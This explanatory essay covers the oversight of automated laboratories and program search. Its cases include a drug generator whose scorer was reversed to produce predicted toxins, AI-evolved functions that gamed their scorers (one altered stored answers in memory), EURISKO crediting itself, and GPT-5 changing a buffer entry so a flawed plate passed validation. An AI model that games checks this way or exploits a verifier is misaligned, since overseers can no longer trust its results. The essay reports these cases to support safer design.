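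The compound Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the partial successes, illustrates the argument. The Materials Project predicts that nickel and antimony occupy separate positions. Antimony has far more electrons than nickel, so this ordering should produce a very strong peak at 17.9°, which is much weaker when the two metals mix at random. The A-Lab's measurement lacks this strong peak, and the rest of the pattern resembles that of a disordered compound of the same composition that another group reported in 2003. The structure file that the A-Lab team published with its fit also has nickel and antimony mixed, although the paper named the ordered structure as the target. The corrected supplement from Szymanski and colleagues cites a 2006 study that found the same mixing. The evidence against the ordered structure is therefore strong.

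For Mg₃NiO₄, which formed only after people reground the sample, Leeman and colleagues could also check the composition. The repeating unit of pure magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. In a random mixture the width should change in proportion to the nickel content. The product measured 4.203, which gives

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

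or about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The peak that ordering should add near 21.1° was missing. The product was probably an ordinary mixture of two oxides that chemists have studied for years.

Other cases are harder to decide. The ordered and disordered versions of MgTi₂NiO₆ have almost identical patterns, and the known disordered version fits the data adequately. The critics prefer the disordered version because a claim of novelty should not rest on data that a known compound can explain. That is a sensible rule for announcing discoveries, but it does not show that the ordered compound is absent. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's fixed scan began at 10°, so it could not have provided the evidence needed to choose between the two explanations.

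### The reply and the correction

Ceder responded to the first criticisms in December 2023. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but wrote that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", as Chemistry World (2024) reports. He also published extra data, which VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This evidence does not show whether the products were ordered, because an ordered crystal and its disordered counterpart can contain the same ingredients.

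*Author Correction*, published by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues more than two years later, explains that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. That left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand. The new analysis, which reviewers assessed, supported 36 successes and left four inconclusive. This set differs from the 36 compounds that the critics examined, because the corrected count excludes Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two compounds that needed human help.

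The supplement now lists earlier reports of related materials. Of the 42 targets that the robots or staff had at some point reported making, 38 have a published report of the same compound or a close relative. The critics also dispute the evidence for the remaining four. They consider three of the fits too poor to show anything, and the fourth target, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should have almost the same pattern as a known compound without calcium.

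Both sides now agree that the original claim of novelty was misleading or at least open to misreading, and that the automated analysis was worse than a specialist's. They still disagree about what counts as making a target. Szymanski and colleagues accept either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version, and report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues argue that the two versions are not equivalent, because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

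The broader definition is reasonable for grading a robot's ability to make a given composition. It is less suitable for testing the database's predictions, because a disordered product counts as a success even if the predicted structure did not form. Under a strict test, the eight cases where the structure file differed from the prediction would have counted as failures of the original hypothesis, and each replacement as a new hypothesis.

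### Why the check needs a wider set of explanations

As with BCY1, repeating the experiments would not have exposed the problem, because the software would have compared each new pattern with the same candidates. The critics made progress by checking whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or mixtures of these could explain each pattern. They could use the whole ICSD and the older literature, including reports, not given to the A-Lab, of the target compounds.

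Leeman and colleagues also judged the fits differently. They point out that a missing peak can raise the overall mismatch as much as slightly wrong peak shapes do. A program that only minimises the mismatch treats these errors as equal, but a missing peak may refute the whole model. An overseer should therefore ask which observation would distinguish the claimed result from its best-known alternative, and whether the laboratory made that observation.

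A "none of the above" option would catch some of these errors. The program described earlier reported 91% confidence in the first of two models, which gave the data probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. If the program also included an unknown explanation, as likely beforehand as each model, that gave the data a probability of 0.01, confidence in the first model would fall to 0.001 / 0.0111, or about 9%. The program would then report that the answer is probably unknown. The 0.01 is hard to choose because nobody can calculate exactly what an unspecified compound would produce. A simpler version would report "unknown" whenever the best fit leaves important peaks unexplained.

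Such an alarm might have stopped many of the 18 very poor fits. It would help less with disorder. In 13 of the 24 disorder cases, the critics found neither a very poor fit nor a changed structure, so the ordered model probably fitted well enough not to trigger the alarm. An "unknown" option helps only when every candidate fits badly, not when a missing candidate would fit as well as a listed one.

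Unexplained results can still be useful to an automated laboratory. While the A-Lab was trying to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, one powder showed peaks that matched nothing in either database. Because the recipe behaved differently from the others, ARROWS3 could treat it as a separate reaction path without identifying the phase. It then tried the recipe at higher temperatures, which led to the successful synthesis.

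### What has changed since

*Dara* (2025) describes a later identification program from Ceder's group that considers several explanations at once. The program searches combinations of phases from a database, fits them to the measured pattern and ranks the results. It groups phases with similar patterns, including solid solutions (crystals in which elements mix in variable proportions), so that a chemist can see which alternatives remain. The developers compared it with human analysis and with Jade, another analysis program. Ranking several explanations directly addresses the problem of a single overconfident answer, but a compound missing from the database cannot appear in the ranked list.

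*Scientific Workflows and Autonomous Analysis in Solid-State Synthesis with A-Lab* (Ceder, 2024) reports that the A-Lab now examines samples automatically with an electron microscope as well as X-rays. Electron microscopes can help identify which elements are in each part of a mixed powder, but measuring composition alone cannot show whether the atoms are ordered.

Self-driving laboratories have become more open in how they choose experiments. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first generation as confined to narrow domains and dependent on human-written rules. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Ceder's group, 2026) presents a version of the A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, in which a language-model agent designs experiments by proposing explanations for earlier results and generalising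 from them. This widens the range of hypotheses about what to make next, but the agent still depends on the instruments and their software to identify what it has made. If the software misidentifies a sample, the agent may build its next explanation on the error.

Better planning also does not fix the predictions. Juelsholt (2026) finds in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the confusion between known disordered compounds and new ordered ones persists in MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates candidate materials. According to Juelsholt, MatterGen predicts compounds that were already in its training data.

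People therefore still have to verify claims of discovery, which may limit the time automation saves. The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample. A practical compromise would be for software to screen routine results and for specialists to review only claims of novelty, using the full pattern, the rejected alternatives and the relevant literature.

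## Chemistry: hazards inside a fixed space, and agents that plan freely

The A-Lab's builders could exclude toxic and radioactive elements before the first run because its targets came from a list. Programs that invent drug molecules usually have no such list. They learn from examples to write plausible molecules in a chemical notation. The notation and the examples fix the space of molecules they can write, but that space is far too large for anyone to read through. In 2022 a small drug-discovery company reported that a space learned from medicines also contained thousands of molecules predicted to be poisonous.

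### A drug generator with its scorer reversed

The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals of North Carolina, had built a molecule generator to look for new medicines. Ekins explains in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the company trained it on a public collection of mostly drug-like molecules, which chemists can make and the body is likely to absorb. Other models predicted how strongly each new molecule would act on a disease target and how toxic it would be. A score that rewarded predicted activity and penalised predicted toxicity steered the generator towards better candidates.

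The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons control asked the company how someone might misuse such technology. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, and his colleague Fabio Urbina answered by making the scorer reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the generator produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the set threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, which the researchers recognised by comparing structures with public databases. Many others were new, and the models predicted they would be more toxic than the known agents.

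An invented example shows why the generator needed no new chemistry. Suppose the score is activity minus toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Molecule A has an activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, and molecule B has an activity of 0.7 and a toxicity of 0.9. A scores 0.7 and B scores −0.2, so the search favours A. If the score adds toxicity instead of subtracting it, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.6, so the search favours B, although the space of molecules is the same.

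The researchers changed only the measure of success, one of the four things a designer can fix. They turned the penalty on toxicity into a reward and chose which kind of toxicity to aim for. The original penalty had kept the search away from the poisons but had not removed them from the space.

Cleaning the training data would not have been enough either, because the generator produced known warfare agents even though they were absent from that data. An overseer therefore has to screen the generator's output. A chemist who spent one minute on each of the 40,000 molecules would need about 667 hours, or 83 working days. Software could screen them quickly with a toxicity model, but a toxicity model also made the harmful search possible. Such a filter would protect against accidents, but not against misuse by users who can reverse it.

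For this reason, several of Ekins's later recommendations concern access, including a waiting list for new users, human involvement, and an interface through which the operator controls how people use the model. These measures can protect one company's software, but they do less to limit the general capability, because the generator was built on open-source software and resembled other programs that anyone could download.

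The run would also have been hard to spot from outside. Urbina said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". A log of the software, computing time and number of molecules would have looked like one from ordinary drug design. An overseer would have needed a record of the objective to notice the difference.

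### A predicted molecule is not a made one

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational drug design, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily someone can redirect a generator, but not how toxic its products are.

This is a fair limit on the claim, because a model's toxicity predictions can be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those it was trained on. The known warfare agents confirm that the search reached real poisons, since scientists had established their toxicity independently. However, they give an attacker little that is not already in public databases. The new molecules might offer more, but only to someone who could also work out how to make them, obtain the ingredients and do the laboratory work safely.

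The generator could do none of this. It could only output a file of structures, and the remaining steps depended on people, whom suppliers and regulators can check. A language-model agent connected to a laboratory can take over some of those steps.

### Coscientist and its four commands

Coscientist, built at Carnegie Mellon University on OpenAI's GPT-4, was an early example of an agent that plans freely. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes the four commands its planner could use: search the web, run Python code, read equipment documentation and carry out an experiment. The planner could propose any procedure it could express in text or code. It could operate a small liquid-handling robot and send instructions to Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs customers' experiments remotely.

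In the main test, the agent received a plate of stock solutions and had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program used the wrong name for a heating command, so the agent consulted the documentation and corrected it. Chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions. People moved the plates but made none of the decisions.

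The safeguards were modest. Python code ran in an isolated container to protect the user's computer, and the robot could use only the solutions on its plate. Boiko and colleagues withheld the full code and prompts, pending US regulation of AI in science. One run at the cloud laboratory injected an air bubble along with the sample, an error that no one could have found by reading the agent's text. King lists a high risk of hardware damage from failed plans as a main limitation of Coscientist and of ChemCrow, a similar agent. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave ChemCrow 18 expert-designed tools, and it planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

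### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

More recent experiments are much larger. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and many salts, sugars and other ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues report the design and results in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

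Each experiment used a plastic plate with 384 small wells, which held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. GPT-5 chose the mixtures. A validation program checked that every ingredient was available, that the volumes were allowed and that the layout included the required controls. Robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results, recorded its conclusions in notebook entries and designed the next batch.

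Over six rounds, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report, and yielded 27% more of it. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the improvement. Before that round, staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, gave the model internet access and supplied the paper that described the earlier record. The comparison with that record also relies on the paper's published figures.

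GPT-5 could write any hypothesis in its notebook but could test only mixtures of listed ingredients. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. The model suggested more than 20 further ingredients, and staff bought the commercially available ones and added them to the list. Staff had to obtain and add each new ingredient before the model could use it, which gave them a natural point for a safety review.

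Two flawed plates passed the validation program. In one, GPT-5 changed the entry for a required buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the real volume exceeded the limit. The staff then fixed that flaw in the program. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. Both errors were harmless here, but a large dosing error could cause harm in a laboratory that stocks more reactive materials.

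The validation program checked whether the robots could carry out a design but did not separately test for danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the results may have implications for biosecurity, which the company assesses under its own risk framework. It also says that people had to oversee protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients.

### Who approves a run

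Approval can cover a whole series of experiments. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested this arrangement at the University of Toronto with an agent that chose measurements for a chemical analyser. The agent had first proposed comparing six oxidants for making a dye, and chemists reviewed the design. People prepared the plate, whose 28 wells held each oxidant at four strengths, plus four controls.

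A researcher then approved the objective, the instrument method, the sample volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of measurements. Once a separate switch was on, the agent could order measurements without further approval, but each request went through only if software confirmed that it was within the approved limits, that the sample existed and that the instrument was free. The agent had no direct connection to the instrument.

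The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Eight were repeats or duplicates, three came when the instrument was busy or its queue was full, and one was an attempt to start before the researcher had switched the agent on. All 12 occurred in the first 52 minutes. The agent later worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher and submitted 13 wells. It identified the best condition, and a separate analysis of the data gave the same result.

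The interface had no way to amend an approved plan. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every well, which required raising the maximum from 20 measurements to 30, so the team changed the stored record directly. The change was harmless, but it bypassed the approval step. The team also never tested the emergency stop during the experiment.

A tight limit on measurements can improve the search as well as contain it. When Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data with Claude Opus 5 as the agent, the agent typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the single replay that allowed all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best well only at the 21st.

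### Agents that extend what a laboratory can do

Other recent agents can form hypotheses more freely but still work with limited equipment. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes explanations of how a crystal film grows and then tries to refute them, partly by testing conditions it predicts will fail. In 18 experiments, it found that good films form only in a narrow range of temperatures. The agent could revise its explanation freely, but every test used the same automated film-growing system.

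A self-building laboratory removes part of that restriction. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which procedures a goal requires, writes the missing ones and practises them in a simulated copy of the laboratory before trying them on real robots. In one test, the system made light-emitting nanocrystals in a 96-well plate. The agent wrote a protocol of 236 commands for the liquid-handling robot, and a robot arm then sealed the plate and loaded it into an optical reader.

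A human operator approved the plan. The system then recorded a digital fingerprint of the protocol file, and the gateway to the robot would reject any file with a different fingerprint. This prevents changes after review, but it can't show that the reviewer understood all 236 commands. Speed limits and force sensors protect people near the robot arm, and an operator can stop the work at any time. Agents also propose dangerous scenarios and test them in simulation. That search has its own hypothesis space, so it will miss any hazard the agents don't propose or the simulation doesn't represent.

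The arrangements in these laboratories differ mainly in which decisions people keep.

| System | What the agent can propose | What it can physically do | Who approves a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Any procedure in text or code | Run a liquid handler and cloud-laboratory instruments | The user sets the task; the agent made the later decisions in the main test |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Any explanation, but only mixtures of listed ingredients | Mix, incubate and measure through protocols written by staff | Software checks each design; staff add ingredients |
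| Toronto measurement agent | Experiments, interpretations and the order of measurements | Measure samples that people have prepared | A researcher approves the limits once; software checks each request |
| Self-building laboratory | Plans, protocols and new robot skills | Operate several instruments and robots, with new procedures as needed | An operator approves the plan; the gateway rejects altered protocols |

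Human supervision remains common even in laboratories with advanced software. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google's experimental laboratory agent checks a simulated workbench for collisions, empty pipettes and mismatched containers before it sends instructions. Researchers still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and watch the robot.

### Screening once and screening every time

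An expert can screen a short list of candidates, such as Adam's, once before the first run. The 2022 generator had a fixed space but no readable list, so an expert could not screen its candidates this way. With an open-ended agent, the overseer can still list the materials and equipment. Coscientist, for example, could search a catalogue of 1,110 samples at Emerald Cloud Lab. An expert could review each sample but not every combination, because the samples form 615,495 pairs and about 227 million groups of three, even before accounting for quantities, temperatures or the order of mixing.

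A review of materials can therefore keep the most dangerous ingredients out of the building, but each protocol still needs a check for harmful combinations. Equipment limits, such as a heater that cannot exceed a safe temperature, help when screening misses a hazard. The self-building laboratory needs more frequent equipment reviews than Adam did, because each new robot skill expands what the system can physically do.

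Software can also screen requests before any laboratory work begins. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, a program that examines the apparent intent of a chemistry question, consults safety databases and regulations, and blocks dangerous requests. A database lookup would probably catch the known warfare agents from the 2022 demonstration. The new molecules were not in any database, so the program could catch them only by predicting their toxicity or recognising the purpose of the request.

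The evidence is strongest for checks on whether a plan will run. Only two of Ginkgo's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, and the Toronto checks stopped duplicate and premature requests. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports that an agent with automatic validation produced a working protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time in three simulated laboratories. A dangerous protocol can pass all of these checks if its format and equipment settings are valid.

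Evidence on hazard screening is much weaker. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety design for robotic laboratories. It cites critical deficiencies in AI models' safety awareness on a test called LabSafety Bench, and argues for independent barriers between an AI's plan and the physical equipment. Newer models may do better on the test, but a model that answers safety questions well may still write an unsafe protocol. Liu and colleagues state that their checks are operational rather than chemical, and suggest adding a separate agent to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits.

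Safe operation cannot fill this gap, because if an agent never proposes anything dangerous, a perfect screen and a useless one produce the same record. An overseer has to test the screen with dangerous proposals, in a simulator or with the equipment disconnected, and count how many get through. The screen must catch 299 independent test cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such proposals, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The result would apply only to the kinds of hazard tested, so the test cases should include unfamiliar molecules and harmful combinations of permitted materials.

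## Program search: fixed languages, open languages and fixed checkers

In a chemistry laboratory, the reagents and equipment limit what an agent can do, however freely it plans. A system that searches for computer programs is limited instead by the language it writes in, the computer that runs its programs and the test that the programs must pass.

Program synthesis is the search for a program that meets a specification, which can be a logical formula, a set of examples or a score to maximise. Suppose a program must turn x = 2 and y = 3 into 7. The expressions x × y + 1, 2 × x + y and x + y + 2 all do this. If the program must also turn x = 4 and y = 1 into 5, x × y + 1 is the only one of the three that works.

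### How quickly a small grammar grows

A simple grammar for such expressions has five leaves (x, y, 1, 2 and 3) and four operators (+, −, × and ÷). An expression is either a leaf or an operator with a smaller expression on each side. An expression with n operators always has n + 1 leaves, so the number of expressions with n operators is

C(n) · 4ⁿ · 5ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n), the Catalan number, counts the ways to place the brackets. With two operators there are two bracketings, 16 choices of operators and 125 choices of leaves, which makes 4,000 expressions.

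| Operators | Bracketings | Expressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 14 | 11,200,000 |

A fifth operator adds another 672 million. Some of these expressions are equivalent, such as x + y and y + x, but removing duplicates would still leave far too many to read. Reading just the expressions with up to four operators, at one per second, would take about 396 eight-hour days. This space is still completely specified, and its finite-space bound, at the error rates used earlier, is only 193 examples.

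An overseer can also rule out some dangers without reading any expressions. No expression in this language can open a file, use a network or run forever, because the grammar has no operation that does so. The worst an expression can do is divide by zero. To be sure of this, the overseer only has to read the grammar and the short program that evaluates the expressions. The guarantee holds for any number of expressions, as long as the language stays this limited.

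### Languages that grow

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, is a program-synthesis system that extends its own language. It starts with a small set of functions and tries to solve a collection of tasks. It then turns fragments that recur in its solutions into new functions in the language. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need.

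The toy grammar shows why this helps. The expression (x × x + 1) ÷ (x × x + 2) has five operators, so a search in order of size might have to try hundreds of millions of expressions before finding it. Suppose x × x has already appeared in several solutions and the system adds it as a sixth leaf, s. The expression then becomes (s + 1) ÷ (s + 2), which has three operators, and the enlarged grammar has only 414,720 expressions of that size.

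The new leaf is an abbreviation, so the system can't express anything that the original grammar couldn't express at greater length, and the guarantee about files and networks still holds. In practice, though, every search has a limit on size or time, and the system can now reach some expressions that were previously too long to fit within it. An overseer of a system like DreamCoder could see where the search is heading by reading the list of added functions, which is much shorter than the list of programs.

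A designer who knows every component can still misjudge what combinations of them will do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, including one from the physicist Mario Krenn. In 2014 Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from a fixed set of lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory equipment. When an arrangement gave an interesting result, the program added it to its toolkit as a single component.

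Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, meaning the pair had three possible shared states. He expected the combination to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later the program had found an arrangement with 10. It had used the choice of crystal as an extra property that could be entangled. Other physicists had invented this technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know about it. The program only simulated experiments, so the surprise did no harm.

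Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, from the 1970s and 1980s, did more than add abbreviations. King describes them as attempts to generate new concepts, conjectures and heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search). EURISKO could also rewrite its heuristics, including those that governed how it rewrote others. In a story that AI researchers often repeat, one heuristic received a very high rating by adding its name to the discoveries of other heuristics. A system that can edit the record of which heuristics get credit can raise a rating without discovering anything. Keeping the scorer in a separate program that the system cannot change prevents it from raising ratings in this way.

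### FunSearch: one function in a fixed skeleton

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combined a language model with a separate, fixed scorer. Its best-known task was the cap set problem. In this problem, each point in a grid has coordinates that are 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest set of points that contains no line.

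The language model wrote a priority function, a short piece of Python code that gives each point a number. The rest of the program was fixed. It used the numbers to build a set of points and checked that the set was valid. High-scoring functions went back to the model, which wrote altered versions of them.

The
size of the set can depend on the priority function, as a three-dimensional grid of 27 points shows. Suppose the fixed program adds points in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line. If the function ranks every point without a 2 in its coordinates first, the program accepts all eight of them and then rejects the other 19. This gives a valid set of eight points, but the largest possible set has nine. A better priority function would produce a set of nine without any change to the fixed program.

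In higher dimensions, FunSearch found larger sets than mathematicians had known. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and that the progress therefore came from repeated small improvements to the code. By reading the code for a related problem, the developers also learned that one function used each coordinate's position only through its remainder after division by four, so it gave the same priority to points that differed only by certain rotations of their coordinates.

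After seeing what an open search had produced, the developers guessed that larger sets with this symmetry existed and restricted the search to symmetric sets. The smaller hypothesis space soon yielded much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound for the cap set problem. If the guess had been wrong, the restriction would have excluded the best sets, and nothing in the restricted search would have revealed the mistake.

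### AlphaEvolve: whole programs

FunSearch usually evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can evolve an entire file with hundreds of lines in any programming language and spend hours evaluating each version on specialised hardware. It also needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas FunSearch used millions. Other groups have since released similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

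Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the improvements included new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line in every direction. Setting up a problem took a few hours on average.

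One of their examples shows why searching through programs can work better than searching through solutions. The task is to connect 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four edges. Each of the 1,225 pairs of points may or may not have an edge, so there are 2¹²²⁵ possible graphs, or more than 10³⁶⁸. The best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description in code, as many elegant mathematical objects do. A search that favours short programs can therefore reach it without passing through the many irregular graphs nearby.

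Checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A computer can go through all 1,225 pairs of points and confirm that pairs joined by an edge share no neighbour and that all other pairs share at most one. The check is exact, takes a fraction of a second, and is the same whether the graph came from a mathematician, a language model or a random guess.

AlphaEvolve's programs usually search for a solution rather than describe one. Each program tries to improve the best solution so far, typically within a time limit such as 100 seconds, so a final result can depend on a long chain of different programs. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this makes the search harder to interpret, but point out that people can still study the object it produces. An overseer who cares only about that object can largely ignore the programs, but one who cares about what the programs did to the computer has to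 examine thousands of them.

In a space this open, the choice of language model matters more. On one simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run an inexpensive model many times, for a few dollars. The same model failed to produce the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model produced more varied ideas. Changing the model can change what a system will propose, even if the language, the scorer and the permitted actions stay the same.

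### What happens when the scorer is wrong

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) summarises this kind of search in one line:

p* = argmax V(p), for p in P

Here P is the set of programs, V is the score the scorer gives each program, and p* is the program with the highest score. A small grammar constrains the result along with V, but if P includes any program someone can write in Python, nearly all the constraint has to come from V, and any mistake in V becomes part of what the search optimises.

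Suppose a search has to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with the highest possible average, subject to the rule that it never exceeds 1. The highest average the rule allows is 1. The scorer calculates the average exactly but checks the rule only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function 1000·sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all 101 of those points, but it rises to 1,000 between them and has an average of 500. Adding more points doesn't solve the problem, because another function can still exceed 1 between them. A sound scorer needs a method that covers the whole interval, such as a proof.

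FunSearch's scorer had more practical weaknesses. Novikov lists several ways in which evolved functions raised their scores without solving the problem:

- changing their input data or the program's global variables
- returning complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones
- returning lists of identical values, which set off special cases in the scorer
- locating the correct answer in the computer's memory and altering it so that it was easier to match

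In the last case the scorer compared each output with a stored answer, and the code under test could access both. The designers had restricted the hypothesis to a single function, but the function could contain any Python code, so its action space included everything the Python process could do. Novikov thinks that running code written by a language model is especially prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving restricted kinds of object. The toy grammar supports this view, since none of its expressions could alter the computer's memory.

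A restricted space does not make a bad scorer safe. In a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary program to connect transistors on a circuit board to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. The program could only open and close switches between fixed components. It still earned a near-perfect score with a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scorer sampled the output for two thousandths of a second, and the signals looked stable over such a short time.

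Language models can also be poor scorers of other models' programs. ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, used one model to write puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments describing its code as needing advanced skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so a collection of simple scripts appeared to cover a wide range of skills. Showing the second model only the code fixed this.

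These cases suggest some precautions for open program search. An overseer can run each candidate in a separate process from the scorer, pass only plain data between them, reject outputs of the wrong type and keep correct answers where the candidate cannot read them. The overseer should then test the final object with a second check that is written independently and is exact wherever possible. These precautions do not help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. The radio, for example, did not need access to the scorer's code to score well.

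### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the most reliable scorers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, treats a theorem as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it, so finding a proof is a form of program synthesis. The specification covers every case, so a search cannot exploit gaps between test points.

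Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel verifies it. An agent can look for a proof by any method, including guesswork, and can write as much helper code as it likes, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Lean's designers wrote its precise rules in advance, so it is technically a fixed language. But it can express almost all of modern mathematics, and users can add new definitions, so the rules do little to limit what an agent can propose.

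Until recently people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of combined labour and has roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

The kernel itself can contain errors. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that could make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a repost by skybrian, recounts that Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and that the disproof depended on the bug. The developers fixed the kernel an hour after they received a report isolating the problem.

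The usual defence is to check a proof with several programs written by different people. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one at the time, and Kumar showed that one file could exploit both. Independent programs protect well against accidental errors, which are unlikely to affect all of them in the same way, but less well against someone who looks for a weakness in each.

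Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, describes a stronger solution in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That observation is reassuring, but the FunSearch examples are a reason not to rely on it, since a search can find a weakness in its scorer without being told to look for one.

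### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

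As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out, there was no mathematical paper. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A reviewer who spent one second on each line would need about 590 eight-hour days just to read it. Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, with nearly 300,000 theorems.)

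The certificate rests on four findings:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The whole library compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the library is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several checkers accept the proof, including Lean's kernel, con-leche and a similar verified checker called con-ron.

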